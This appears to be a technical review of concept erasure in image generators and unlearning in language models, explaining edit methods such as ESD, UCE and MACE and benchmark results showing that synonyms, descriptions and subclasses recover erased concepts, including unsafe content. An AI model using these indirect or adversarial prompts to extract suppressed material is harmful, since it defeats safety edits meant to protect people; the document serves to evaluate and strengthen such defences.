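# How well concept erasure and unlearning withstand indirect prompts in image and language models

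## Concept erasure, unlearning and indirect prompts explained

Concept erasure edits a trained image generator so that it stops producing a chosen thing, such as dogs, a living person's face or a painter's style. *EMMA* (Wei, Nakashima and Garcia, 2025), a set of tests for such edits, shows that a model edited to erase "dog" still draws a dog when the prompt describes a loyal and energetic companion with a wagging tail.

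Language models have the same difficulty. Unlearning means changing a trained language model so that it behaves as if it had never learned some chosen material, such as a person's private details, a copyrighted book or instructions for something dangerous. In both concept erasure and unlearning, the target is the concept or fact that is supposed to disappear. A direct prompt names the target or asks for it in the form the developers used when they made the edit. An indirect prompt is a readable prompt that reaches the target another way.

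The motives for concept erasure and unlearning are partly legal and partly about safety. Image generators learn from huge collections of captioned web pictures and, according to *VisualErase* (2026), can therefore reproduce artists' styles, recognisable people and explicit content. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) traces the idea of unlearning to the European "right to be forgotten", which researchers began trying to apply to trained models around 2016. Policymakers and companies now also invoke unlearning for copyright and safety. Whether it can serve these purposes depends on what an edit changes inside the model.

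### How an image generator turns words into a picture

All five erasure methods that Wei and colleagues tested edit versions of Stable Diffusion, a family of image generators. Its design, latent diffusion, comes from Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*. They first train a compressor that turns an image into a smaller grid of numbers, the latent, and back again. Then they add random noise to the latents of real images and train a second network to predict the noise. Write $z_t$ for a latent at noise level $t$, $\epsilon$ for the noise, $y$ for the caption and $\tau_\theta$ for the text encoder, the part that turns words into numbers. Training then minimises the average squared gap between the true noise and the predicted noise:

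$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, \tau_\theta(y)) \rVert^2\,\right]$$

To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise and removes some of the noise that the network predicts. It repeats this on each slightly cleaner result for 25 to 1,000 steps. The compressor's second half then turns the finished latent into pixels.

The prompt enters through the text encoder, which splits it into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each one a vector, a list of numbers. Cross-attention layers carry these vectors into the image network. Each position in the half-finished picture produces a query, and each token produces a key and a value:

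$$\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V, \qquad Q = W_Q\,\varphi(z_t),\quad K = W_K\,\tau_\theta(y),\quad V = W_V\,\tau_\theta(y)$$

Here $\varphi(z_t)$ is the network's internal representation of the latent and $d is the dimension of the vectors. Where a query closely matches a token's key, that token's value makes up a large share of what the layer adds at that position. *TRACE* (2025) stresses that this happens at many denoising steps. The matrices $W_K$ and $W_V$ determine how the words shape the image, so they are an obvious place to edit. Newer generators such as Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX process text and image together in one joint attention step, but the text still enters through the text encoder, as Farashah, Shi and colleagues (2026) point out in *TEA*.

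One more ingredient matters for what follows. In classifier-free guidance, which Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, introduced, the developers blank out the caption for a random share of the training examples, so that a single network learns to predict noise both with and without a prompt. At each step of generation the program combines the two predictions:

$$\tilde{\epsilon} = (1+w)\,\epsilon_\theta(z,c) - w\,\epsilon_\theta(z)$$

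where $c$ is the prompt and $w$ the guidance strength. The same formula reads more easily as the prompted prediction plus $w$ times the difference between prompted and unprompted. At $w=0$ there is no extra push. Raising $w$ exaggerates whatever the prompt contributed, which gives better individual pictures and less variety among them. The difference term also isolates, roughly, what the word "dog" adds to an image, and some erasure methods fine-tune the network to move the opposite way.

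The word "dog" affects the picture only through the vectors the model computes from it, and other words can produce vectors with much the same effect. An edit that changes how the model responds to the vectors for "dog" may therefore leave its response to "wagging tail" unchanged. *Beyond Text Prompts* (2026) describes this as a persistent weakness of methods tied to the particular prompts used during erasure, because a prompt with a related meaning but different wording can bring the concept back.

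### How a language model holds a fact

A language model takes the text so far and gives a probability to every possible next token. Multiplying these probabilities along a passage gives the probability of the whole passage. In *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) use the example "Who wrote *The Origin of Species*?", to which a good model gives a high probability to "Charles" and then, once "Charles" is in place, to "Darwin". Training adjusts the model's weights, often many billions of numbers, to make the words that really come next in an enormous body of text more probable. The weights come to encode facts because doing so improves the model's predictions. Bogen and colleagues contrast models with databases, since a model has no row for Darwin that a developer could find and delete.

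Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) show how scattered a single fact can be in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*. They gave two open models of about eight billion weights prompts such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", and at chosen layers swapped the internal state for Merkel's name with the state for Bill Gates's. If the model still answered "German", those layers were not needed. This process left a minimal set of layers, usually more than one and often with gaps between them. For most facts, at least one alternative set, deeper in the network and longer, could produce the answer when the usual one was out of use. The models had not been edited, so the study did not test unlearning, but it is reasonable to infer that an unlearning method might close one route to a fact and leave another open. A test with a single phrasing therefore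 seems to be weak evidence that a fact has been removed.

### Four protections that people confuse

When a developer reports that a model will not produce something, any of four quite different measures may lie behind the statement.

A filter is separate software that checks the prompt or the output and leaves the model unchanged. Farashah and colleagues note that paraphrases and adversarial attacks easily get past keyword lists and image classifiers. Bogen and colleagues point out that a filter that blocks pictures of Spiderman has to contain information about what Spiderman looks like, so the system as a whole still holds that information even if the model does not. Anyone who can run the model on their own computer can also leave the filter out.

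Refusal training changes a model's weights in order to change its replies. The developer fine-tunes the model on unwanted questions paired with answers such as "I don't know". In *SoK*, a survey of unlearning for language models, Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025) class this as a way of controlling output and accept that the model may still encode the material. There is some evidence that a model's mechanism for declining to answer is separable from its recall of facts. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports a circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku that makes the model reply by default that it doesn't have enough information. Internal features for familiar names switch this circuit off. By interfering with those features, the researchers could make the model answer confidently about a person it had no facts on.

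Editing after training is the measure this subject is mainly about, and it covers both concept erasure and unlearning. The developer starts from a finished model and changes it, usually with a forget set (material the model should lose) and a retain set (material it should keep). Ren and colleagues state the goal formally. Let $p^*$ be the output distribution of an ideal model, retrained without the forget set. The edit should find the distribution $p_u$, among those the method can reach, that comes closest to it:

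$$p_u = \arg\min_{p} D(p, p^*)$$

where $D$ is some measure of distance between distributions. The border with refusal training is blurred in practice, since the same survey lists refusal training among the unlearning methods. A claim of "unlearning" therefore does not by itself tell a reader which was done.

Leaving the material out of training is the only one of the four approaches in which the data never affect the weights. For a model that already exists, this means training a new one from scratch, which researchers often call the "gold standard" but which is expensive. Finding every relevant item in a web-sized collection is also difficult.

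### Indirect prompts, adversarial prompts and prompt injection

There are several kinds of indirect prompts, and an edit that withstands one may fail against another. The first three rows below apply to image generators and the rest to language models, though most kinds have a counterpart for the other type of model.

| Kind | Target | Direct prompt | Indirect prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synonym | cats | an image of a cat | an image of a kitten |
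| Description | dogs | an image of a dog | a loyal companion with a wagging tail |
| Subclass | vehicles | an image of a vehicle | an image of a car |
| Reworded question | Darwin wrote *The Origin of Species* | Who wrote *The Origin of Species*? | Whose name is on the title page of *The Origin of Species*? |
| Chain of related facts | Austin is the capital of Texas | What is the capital of Texas? | What is the capital of the state that contains Dallas? |
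| Translation | Darwin wrote *The Origin of Species* | Who wrote *The Origin of Species*? | Qui a écrit *L'Origine des espèces* ? |

These kinds overlap. Wei and colleagues group "kitten" with synonyms and nicknames as variants of "cat", though a stricter reader would call it a subclass.

There is direct evidence of why the indirect prompts in the last two rows might work. When Claude 3.5 Haiku gets the Dallas question, Anthropic's researchers can identify an intermediate step that represents Texas, which then connects to Austin. When they swapped the Texas features for California ones, the answer changed to Sacramento. So the model was joining two separate facts, and a person can get the fact about Austin without mentioning Texas. On translation, the same work found that asking for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese activates a shared core of features, and that the language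 of the reply comes in only at the end. An edit to that shared core should therefore carry over into French, but an edit that only affects how the model handles English phrasing would not.

An adversarial prompt, by contrast, comes from a search. Someone, or more often a program, tries many candidates, scores each by whether it brings back the target, and keeps the ones that score best. A prompt found this way is adversarial whether it is a string of nonsense or reads as plain English. The two kinds of prompt support different conclusions about an edit. If a description of a dog brings back a dog, ordinary users will run into the gap without trying. If only a long search recovers the target, the edit may be good enough for casual use and still fail against someone determined.

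Indirect prompts are different from indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model will read, such as a web page or an email, in the hope that the model will follow them. Prompt injection concerns whose instructions the model follows, and it need not involve an erased concept or fact.

### Suppression, removal and how to measure them

Suppression means that the target no longer appears in ordinary use but can still be recovered from the model. Removal means that the model holds no more of the target than a model that never learned it. Papers use these terms differently. Bogen and colleagues use "removal" more narrowly, for taking data out before training, and classify nearly all edits to a finished generative model as suppression. Ren and colleagues sort methods by what their designers intended, but report growing evidence that methods intended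 to remove may in practice only suppress. For image generators, *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (2025) bases one of its arguments on the assumption that traces of a concept can remain after it disappears from a model's main behaviour.

The definition of removal compares the edited model with a never-trained control, meaning a comparable model trained without the target, because a model can sometimes produce a target it was never trained on. A model that has never encountered a particular phone number can still produce it because it has learned what phone numbers look like, and a model trained without a single licensed picture of Spiderman may draw something close to him from what it has learned elsewhere. The control shows how much guessing and the prompt itself can produce. On questions with four answer options, guessing alone gets about a quarter right, so a score of 27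 per cent from an edited model is little evidence that it retains the target knowledge.

Building such a control requires deciding what counts as part of the target. Bogen and colleagues ask whether a model built without Spiderman should also exclude photographs of people in Spiderman Halloween costumes. Their example is CommonCanvas, an image generator that can draw Mickey Mouse even though its training set included him only in personal photographs, not in unlicensed copyrighted pictures. Ren and colleagues' formula compares only outputs, and two models can give matching answers on every prompt a tester tries while their weights differ a good deal. Agreement with the control on a list of questions is therefore evidence of removal, but not proof.

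The usual yardstick is the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which a judge (a person or, more often, a classifier) decides that the target has come back. Farashah and colleagues give the quantity behind it a precise form under the name "concept risk". It is the chance that a random prompt from a given collection leads the edited model to an output in which the judge finds the target:

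$$\text{risk}(M, Q) = \Pr_{x \sim Q}\big(J(M(x)) = 1\big)$$

Here $M$ is the edited model, $Q$ the distribution from which each prompt $x$ comes, and $J$ the judge, which returns 1 for an output that shows the target and 0 for any other. An attack success rate estimates this probability from a finite number of tries, so it depends on the prompts and the judge as well as the model. Changing the prompts from "an image of a dog" to the wagging-tail prompt can raise the rate from near zero to a substantial level with no change in the model. The rate also depends on whether the tester counts prompts or images. Wei and colleagues generate thirty images per prompt, and a tester who scored a prompt as a success if any of the thirty showed a dog would report a higher rate than one who counted each image separately.

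Results also depend on the tester's access to the model. A tester with black-box access can only send inputs and read outputs, as with a chatbot on a website. A tester with white-box access can also read or change the model's internals, and a developer who publishes the weights gives everyone this access. White-box access allows searches that use the model's internal signals, and it allows relearning, in which further training of the edited model brings the target back. An edit can hold up well when people can only use the model through a website but fail quickly once the weights are public, so a claim that knowledge is gone has to specify what access the testers had.

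## How image generators are edited to lose a concept

The five erasure methods that Wei and colleagues tested all change the image network, usually in its cross-attention layers. The methods differ in what the developer supplies and in what the model should draw when someone asks for the erased concept. The last column of the table below gives the replacement Wei and colleagues describe for "cat".

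| Method | What the developer supplies | Weights that change | Replacement for "cat" |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | the name | cross-attention layers, or all the other layers | none (a blank prompt) |
| UCE | the name, a replacement, concepts to keep | key and value matrices | animal |
| Concept Ablation | the name, a replacement, about 1,000 generated pictures | usually key and value matrices | animal |
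| Forget-Me-Not | the name, a few pictures | cross-attention layers, or the whole image network | none |
| MACE | the name, a replacement, eight generated pictures | key and value matrices | sky |

### Pushing away from the name

ESD, short for Erased Stable Diffusion, needs only the name of the concept. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, use two copies of the generator, one frozen and one in training. At each step the copy in training produces a half-finished picture from the name, say "dog". The frozen copy then predicts the noise in that picture twice, once with the name as its prompt and once with no prompt. The training target starts from the prediction with no prompt and subtracts a multiple of the difference between the two, which is roughly the contribution of "dog":

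$$\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c,t)\;\leftarrow\;\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,t)-\eta\,\big[\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,c,t)-\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,t)\big]$$

Here $\theta^*$ stands for the frozen weights, $\theta$ for the weights being trained, $c$ for the name and $\eta$ for the strength of the edit. At $\eta=1$, the name pushes the picture away from a dog as strongly as it used to push towards one. Classifier-free guidance should then amplify this push.

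The formula comes from an aim that concerns images and not words. The edited model should produce an image $x$ with probability

$$P_\theta(x)\;\propto\;\frac{P_{\theta^*}(x)}{P_{\theta^*}(c\mid x)^{\eta}}$$

where $P_{\theta^*}(c\mid x)$ is the probability that the image shows the concept. Anything that looks like a dog should become less likely, whatever the prompt. But the training step is narrower than this aim, because it corrects only the prediction that the model makes when it receives the name.

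ESD has no replacement concept, so it is hard to predict what will appear instead. *All but One*, another paper on erasure, notes a tendency to map the erased concept to completely unrelated ones. In *MACE*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024) used ESD to erase celebrities, and fewer of the resulting pictures contained a face. ESD may also remove only a concept's most distinctive parts. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues erased ten kinds of object, one per model, and the share of pictures in which a classifier recognised the object fell from 78 to 13 per cent on average. For churches it was still 54 per cent, because the edit removed crosses but left the buildings.

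### Redirecting the name

UCE, or Unified Concept Editing, involves no training. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, calculate new key and value matrices directly, in less than a minute. The developer lists the concepts to erase ($E$), gives each one a replacement, and lists concepts to preserve ($P$). Let $c_i$ be the text vector of a concept to erase, $c_i^*$ the vector of its replacement and $W^{\text{old}}$ one of the existing matrices. The desired output for the erased concept is then $v_i^*=W^{\text{old}}c_i^*$, and the new matrix is the one that minimises

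$$\sum_{c_i\in E}\lVert Wc_i-v_i^*\rVert^2+\sum_{c_j\in P}\lVert Wc_j-W^{\text{old}}c_j\rVert^2$$

The first sum is small when the erased name gives the output that its replacement used to give. The second is small when the preserved concepts give the same outputs as before. This is a least-squares problem, and it has an exact solution:

$$W=\Big(\sum_{c_i\in E}v_i^*c_i^{\top}+\sum_{c_j\in P}W^{\text{old}}c_jc_j^{\top}\Big)\Big(\sum_{c_i\in E}c_ic_i^{\top}+\sum_{c_j\in P}c_jc_j^{\top}\Big)^{-1}$$

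The second bracket has an inverse only if the listed concepts together span the text space. *Empty SPACE* (2026) therefore writes UCE with a third term that guarantees an inverse.

After the edit, the name of the artist Kelly McKernan affects the image the way the word "art" did before. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues erased 100 artists at once with little harm to other images, but general image quality collapsed when they erased 500.

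Concept Ablation also redirects a name, but through training. Kumari, Shechtman and colleagues (2023), in *Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, call the replacement an anchor. To erase Grumpy Cat, an animal famous on the internet, they used "cat" as the anchor. ChatGPT wrote 200 prompts about cats, the generator made 1,000 pictures from them, and the researchers then put "Grumpy Cat" in place of "cat" in each prompt. During training they add noise to a picture and bring the model's prediction for the Grumpy Cat prompt closer to its prediction for the cat prompt, by minimising

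$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,w_t\,\lVert \text{sg}\big(\epsilon_\theta(z_t,a,t)\big)-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c,t)\rVert\,\big]$$

where $a$ is the anchor prompt, $c$ the target prompt and $w_t$ a weight that depends on the noise level. The "sg" (stop-gradient) means that training treats the anchor's prediction as fixed, so Grumpy Cat moves towards ordinary cats and not the other way round. Because "Grumpy Cat" contains the word "cat", a further term keeps training the model on ordinary cat pictures with ordinary cat prompts.

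The researchers had first tried training the model to do badly on pictures of the target, but this gradually turned the output to noise and damaged related concepts. They also tried a second version of Concept Ablation, which pairs Grumpy Cat prompts with pictures of ordinary cats and uses the standard training loss. It learned more slowly than the first version and was never clearly better. Wei and colleagues tested this second version, so their results may understate what Concept Ablation can do.

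### Weakening the attention

Forget-Me-Not works on the attention scores, which determine how much each word affects each part of the picture. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Forget-Me-Not*, start with a few pictures of the target, either real or generated. They add noise to one, run the image network on it with a prompt that contains the name, and collect the attention maps $a$ that belong to the name's tokens. Training then reduces

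$$\sum_{a}\lVert a\rVert^2$$

over all the cross-attention layers, until the picture takes almost nothing from the name. This needs as few as 35 steps, or about 30 seconds. For a target that is hard to put into words, the researchers can first work out a new token from the pictures and suppress that instead.

The replacement for the target depends on the rest of the prompt and on what else the model associates with the prompt. The original generator drew Daniel Craig almost every time it was given the prompt "James Bond". After the researchers suppressed Craig, it drew other Bond actors.

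MACE, short for Mass Concept Erasure, combines redirection with weaker attention. It addresses a problem that the other methods mostly overlook. A text encoder mixes information between words, so in "a photo of an airplane" the vectors for "a photo of" also carry information about the airplane. When Lu and colleagues replaced the vector for "puppy" with that of the end-of-prompt marker, the generator still drew a puppy. MACE therefore starts with a least-squares edit, much like UCE's, that gives the surrounding words the keys and values they would have if the prompt had said "sky" instead of "airplane".

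The second step deals with the name itself. The generator makes eight pictures of the target, and a separate program marks where the target is in each one. Training then reduces attention to the name inside the marked area. For each concept, it trains a separate LoRA, a pair of small matrices whose product is added to the original key and value matrices. Most of this training happens at low noise levels. At high noise levels, a portrait of Bill Clinton is still a vague face that could become anyone named Bill, so changes there would also affect portraits of Bill Murray. A final least-squares calculation merges the LoRAs into a single set of matrices.

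All these steps seem to matter. When Lu and colleagues erased 100 celebrities using only the first step, a face detector still recognised 68 per cent of the pictures of them. The full method reduced this to 4 per cent and kept 85 per cent of the pictures of other celebrities recognisable. However, training a LoRA for each concept takes a lot of computation, and *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) points out that MACE cannot be used on autoregressive generators, which build a picture piece by piece instead of removing noise.

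### Why a description can get past the edit

A small example with invented numbers shows what a UCE edit does to words that are not on its list. Suppose the text space has only three axes: the name "dog", the word "animal", and descriptive words such as "wagging tail". Suppose also that the image network receives just two features, a dog feature, written $(1,0)$, and a general animal feature, written $(0,1)$. In the old matrix the name and the descriptive words both lead to the dog feature. The developer erases the name, with "animal" as its replacement, and preserves the other two axes. The second bracket in the solution is then simply the identity matrix, and the edit changes only the first column:

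$$W^{\text{old}}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&1\\0&1&0\end{pmatrix}\qquad W=\begin{pmatrix}0&0&1\\1&1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

The name alone now gives $(0,1)$, which represents an animal but no dog. Suppose the text encoder turns the description "a loyal companion with a wagging tail" into $(0.6,\,0,\,0.8)$. This vector overlaps with the name's because related phrases tend to get similar vectors. The description gave $(1.4,\,0)$ before the edit and gives $(0.8,\,0.6)$ after it, so 57 per cent of the dog feature survives.

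In general, a phrase with $a$ on the name axis and $b$ on the descriptive axis keeps a share $b/(a+b)$ of the dog feature. A close synonym at $(0.9,\,0,\,0.44)$ would keep about a third, and a description with no overlap with the name would keep all of it. An edit anchored to a name should therefore work best on the name, less well on synonyms, and worst on descriptions that produce the same image features with other words. The list of concepts to preserve can make this worse. If it includes "tail" because horses have tails, the edit protects a word that can also help describe the dog.

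A real generator has many layers and is far from linear, so 57 per cent of a feature does not mean dogs in 57 per cent of pictures. The example also does not measure how much real descriptions overlap with real names. But the basic problem does not depend on these numbers. UCE changes only the key and value matrices, so the layers that turn a dog feature into fur and ears work as well as before. Zhang and colleagues define forgetting as separating a concept's prompts from its visual content, which does not require removing that content from the model.

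After Kumari and colleagues erased Van Gogh's style, prompting with the title *The Starry Night* still produced the painting. They could fix this by erasing the title as well, but only because they had noticed it. Wei and colleagues found the same kind of failure when a prompt describing a wagging tail produced a dog.

Some evidence points the other way. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues used ESD to erase five paraphrases of the Eiffel Tower, including "Parisian Iron Lady", and then asked for the tower by name. The original model drew it in 79 of 100 pictures and the edited models in 38 on average. They conclude that ESD responds to the meaning of a phrase and not only to its words, and they report similar results, without figures, when they erased the name and prompted with paraphrases. The edit clearly spread, but nearly half of the towers remained, which looks more like the partial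 overlap in the example than like the loss of the concept.

### What could make an edit reach further

An edit can change layers that do not depend on the prompt. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues compared two similar pictures of cars, only one of which was generated from a prompt containing the word "car". Cross-attention contributed to the car only when the prompt included the word, while self-attention, which relates the parts of a picture to each other, contributed in both cases. They therefore offer two versions of ESD. ESD-x changes only the cross-attention layers and is suited to removing a named artist. ESD-u changes the other layers and is suited to removing nudity, which can appear unprompted.

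ESD-u, the wider edit, removes more of the erased concept but also does more damage to others. The researchers found that erasing Van Gogh with ESD-u also weakened other artists' styles. Lu and colleagues compared the two edits on ten kinds of object. With synonyms as prompts, a classifier still found the erased object in 32 per cent of pictures after ESD-x and 16 per cent after ESD-u. It recognised the objects that should have survived 97 per cent of the time after ESD-x, but only 87 per cent after ESD-u. Even ESD-u is trained on the concept's name, so its effect on a description depends on how much the name and the description share inside the layers it edits.

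Another option is to erase many phrasings at once. In *Beyond Text Prompts*, a language model writes a set of phrases for the target, and each training step uses a random blend of their vectors:

$$e=\sum_i w_i e_i,\qquad w_i\ge 0,\quad \sum_i w_i=1$$

The method then applies an ESD-style target to the blend and adds reference pictures so that the edit does not depend on text alone. But a blend always lies between the phrases it combines, and the paper's examples for "church" ("gothic church", "ancient stone church") all contain the word "church". A description that avoids the word could easily lie outside the blends. In the three-axis example, adding the descriptive words to the list of things to erase would close the gap completely, but those words also describe foxes and horses.

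Farashah and colleagues move the edit to the text encoder. They pair each prompt that contains the concept with a similar one that does not, and train the encoder until a second network can no longer tell the two kinds apart. If the image network receives the same vectors in both cases, it has nothing from which to draw the concept. They prove a bound on concept risk, the probability that a prompt brings the target back:

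$$\text{risk}(\text{concept prompts})\;\le\;\text{risk}(\text{concept-free prompts})+\tfrac12\,d_{\mathcal H}$$

The last term measures how well the best classifier of a certain type can still separate the two sets of vectors. The bound gives a more general guarantee than UCE's because it covers a whole distribution of prompts rather than a list of names, but it does not cover descriptions unlike any in that distribution.

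### Steering the picture during generation

Some methods leave the model's weights unchanged and intervene during image generation. The simplest is a negative prompt. The program puts the unwanted word into the guidance formula in place of the blank prompt, so that each step moves away from it. Safe Latent Diffusion adds a similar push away from a set of unsafe concepts. ESD in effect trains such a push into the weights. In a user study by Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 13 people rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that a picture was by a particular artist. Pictures from the original model averaged 3.21, against 2.22 with a negative prompt, 2.00 with Safe Latent Diffusion and 1.12 after ESD-x. All of the prompts named the artist, so the study did not test indirect descriptions.

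A negative prompt also requires the user to foresee what will go wrong. Zhang and colleagues asked for "a photo of a mango" and kept getting pictures of dogs, apparently because Mango is a popular pet name. Excluding dogs would not have been enough, because people also name their cats Mango.

Other methods act on the attention scores or the text vectors. *You Don't Need All That Attention* (2026) lowers the attention to selected words to stop a generator from copying its training pictures. Projection removes the part of a prompt's vector that points in the direction of the concept. In the three-axis example, projecting out the name turns the description $(0.6,\,0,\,0.8)$ into $(0,\,0,\,0.8)$, and the unedited matrix then gives a dog feature of 0.8, the same as after UCE. So leaving the weights unchanged does not by itself prevent a description from producing the concept.

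Erasure methods also exist for newer generators such as flow-matching models, which predict a velocity (the direction in which a noisy picture should move) instead of the noise. DVE, which *FlowErase-OPD* (2026) uses as a comparison, finds a concept's direction in these models from the difference between the velocities for the target and an anchor.

Intervening during generation takes some extra computation for every picture, as Farashah and colleagues note, and users with their own copy of the model can switch it off, just as they can a filter. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues say the main advantage of changing the weights is that users can't simply switch the change off, and claim that users cannot circumvent ESD even when they have the weights. But Kumari and colleagues accept that someone with full access to the weights could restore a concept removed by their own edit.

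## Synonyms, descriptions and subclasses put to edited image generators

Wei and colleagues built EMMA, presented at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2026, to test on a large scale whether edits tied to a name also hold against synonyms and descriptions. Their 206 targets are 79 everyday objects, 50 celebrities, 40 artists' styles, 30 brand logos and 7 kinds of unsafe content, and they asked for each target in up to five ways. Two use the name, either alone or fused with another word, as in "cutecat". For the other three, which avoid the name, ChatGPT wrote ten variants of each name (such as "kitten"), five one-sentence descriptions, and five longer versions of those descriptions. Celebrities and styles have no variants, since proper names rarely have synonyms.

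An image classifier then checked each picture for the target. Wei and colleagues report the share of pictures without the target as an erasure score. The two tables of their results below instead give the share in which the classifier found the target, which is an attack success rate counted by image. So MACE's erasure scores for objects, 98.6 with names and 70.5 with long descriptions, become 1.4 and 29.5.

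### Everyday objects

| Model | Name | Fused name | Variant | Short description | Long description |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, unedited | 94.3 | 76.1 | 59.1 | 70.7 | 76.8 |
| after Concept Ablation | 83.5 | 73.1 | 59.4 | 74.3 | 78.8 |
| after ESD | 10.3 | 9.0 | 17.9 | 32.4 | 38.3 |
| after UCE | 17.4 | 13.2 | 19.9 | 22.0 | 26.2 |
| after MACE | 1.4 | 2.2 | 9.5 | 23.6 | 29.5 |
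| Stable Diffusion 2.1, unedited | 92.7 | 73.1 | 56.0 | 73.3 | 78.4 |
| after Forget-Me-Not | 94.2 | 74.7 | 58.2 | 74.1 | 78.8 |

Forget-Me-Not and Concept Ablation failed even when the prompt named the object. The model drew the object as often as before after Forget-Me-Not, and nearly as often after Concept Ablation. Their results with descriptions therefore don't show how well erasure withstands indirect prompts.

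ESD, UCE and MACE did work against prompts that named the object. The percentages here are each edited model's rate divided by the unedited model's rate on the same prompts, because even the unedited model often fails to draw an object from a description. For MACE, 1 per cent of the original rate remains with names, 16 per cent with variants, 33 per cent with short descriptions and 38 per cent with long ones. For ESD, the share rises from 11 per cent with names to 50 per cent with long descriptions. It varies less for UCE, at 18 per cent with names and 31 to 34 per cent with variants and descriptions.

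MACE therefore ranks far ahead of UCE when tested only with names, but slightly behind it when tested with long descriptions. One plausible reason is that part of MACE's edit reduces attention to the name's own tokens, which a description doesn't contain.

### Celebrities, styles, logos and unsafe content

The next table shows the other four domains. Each cell gives the rates with names, short descriptions and long descriptions, in that order, as rounded percentages.

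| Model | Celebrities | Artists' styles | Logos | Unsafe content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, unedited | 90 / 4 / 8 | 68 / 19 / 11 | 43 / 20 / 16 | 53 / 25 / 39 |
| after Concept Ablation | 29 / 9 / 11 | 14 / 14 / 9 | 27 / 20 / 18 | 41 / 22 / 34 |
| after ESD | 3 / 1 / 2 | 2 / 7 / 5 | 10 / 15 / 11 | 20 / 17 / 29 |
| after UCE | 0 / 0 / 0 | 5 / 8 / 6 | 6 / 14 / 12 | 38 / 22 / 33 |
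| after MACE | 3 / 2 / 2 | 4 / 12 / 7 | 10 / 13 / 11 | 19 / 21 / 35 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1, unedited | 91 / 7 / 10 | 53 / 20 / 10 | 43 / 19 / 14 | 34 / 30 / 44 |
| after Forget-Me-Not | 78 / 14 / 14 | 24 / 13 / 12 | 24 / 15 / 11 | 33 / 29 / 40 |

The celebrity descriptions hardly test the edits. Before any edit, Stable Diffusion 1.4 drew the right person from a description in only 4 to 8 per cent of pictures, so a rate near zero after an edit doesn't show that the edit worked. After Concept Ablation the rate rose slightly, which erasure shouldn't cause. Rates this low are probably too noisy to interpret.

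Rates for styles and logos are mostly around 10 per cent after an edit, but the unedited model's rates with descriptions are also low, which can make the edits look more effective than they are. With long descriptions of logos, ESD, UCE and MACE leave between two thirds and three quarters of the original rate, compared with 15 to 24 per cent when prompts use names. For unsafe content, they leave 74 to 88 per cent of the original rate with long descriptions. Some of the remaining detections could be false alarms by the classifier, and only a control model never trained on the concepts could show how many.

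### Errors of people and classifiers

A description is a fair test only if it identifies the target. Wei and colleagues showed 94 of their descriptions to four native English speakers, who had to pick the target from a list that also contained two similar concepts and two random ones. They chose correctly for 91 per cent of the short descriptions and 93 per cent of the long ones. Accuracy was 100 per cent for objects and logos but only 80 per cent for artists' styles. This check is rather easy, since a person can pick the best of five options even when the description would also fit many things that are not on the list. It also covered less than 5 per cent of the roughly 2,000 descriptions in the benchmark.

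The classifier is a bigger worry. To choose one for objects, Wei and colleagues took pictures from models edited to erase bicycles, backpacks, cats or fire hydrants, and listed by hand every object they could see. They then compared a person's list $L_{GT}$ with a classifier's list $L_P$:

$$\text{JSI}=\frac{|L_P\cap L_{GT}|}{|L_P\cup L_{GT}|}$$

The best of three classifiers, ML-Decoder, scored 0.97 on pictures from the unedited model but only about 0.68 on pictures from the edited ones. The other two fell further, to 0.51 and 0.37. Such a drop can be expected in general, according to *CRCE* (Xue, Moroshko and colleagues, 2025), because classifiers are less reliable on pictures unlike their training pictures, and edited models can produce strange ones.

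The 0.68 also reflects mistakes about objects other than the target, so it does not mean that the classifier is wrong about the target in a third of cases. In one example, a picture shows a person, a handbag and a backpack. ML-Decoder correctly identifies the backpack, which was the target, but scores 0.75 because it also reports a suitcase. The pictures from the unedited model all came from prompts that named the target, while those from the edited models also came from descriptions, so some of the drop may come from busier scenes rather than from the edits.

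The check does not show whether the classifier produces more false negatives than false positives, so the rates in the tables could be too high or too low. A gap of a few percentage points between two methods therefore means little. Classifier error is less likely to explain MACE's rise from 1 to 30 per cent, especially because other studies with other judges find the same pattern.

### Broad classes and added adjectives

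In *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Findings of EMNLP, 2025), Saha, Saha and colleagues test prompts that go from broad concepts to narrower ones. Their benchmark, SEE, uses the same 79 objects as EMMA, sorted into 11 broad classes. Each object appears alone and with up to three adjectives for size, colour and material, as in "a small red wooden car". There are 64 prompts per object, or 5,056 in total, with four pictures for each prompt. Besides ESD, UCE and MACE, they tested RECE, which also calculates new weights directly, SPM, which attaches a small add-on to the network, and AdvUnlearn, which trains the model against adversarial prompts.

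The researchers first erased a broad class, such as "vehicle", and then asked for its members, such as a car or a red car. They checked the pictures with CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a text. CLIP detected a vehicle in 96 per cent of the pictures from the unedited model and in 92 to 95 per cent of those from the six edited ones, so erasing "vehicle" had almost no effect on cars. In seven of the 11 classes, the rate stayed above 80 per cent with every method. The paper's text gives the number of classes as six in one place and eight in another, but its table supports seven. The lowest rates, 57 to 66 per cent, were for kitchen and indoor items.

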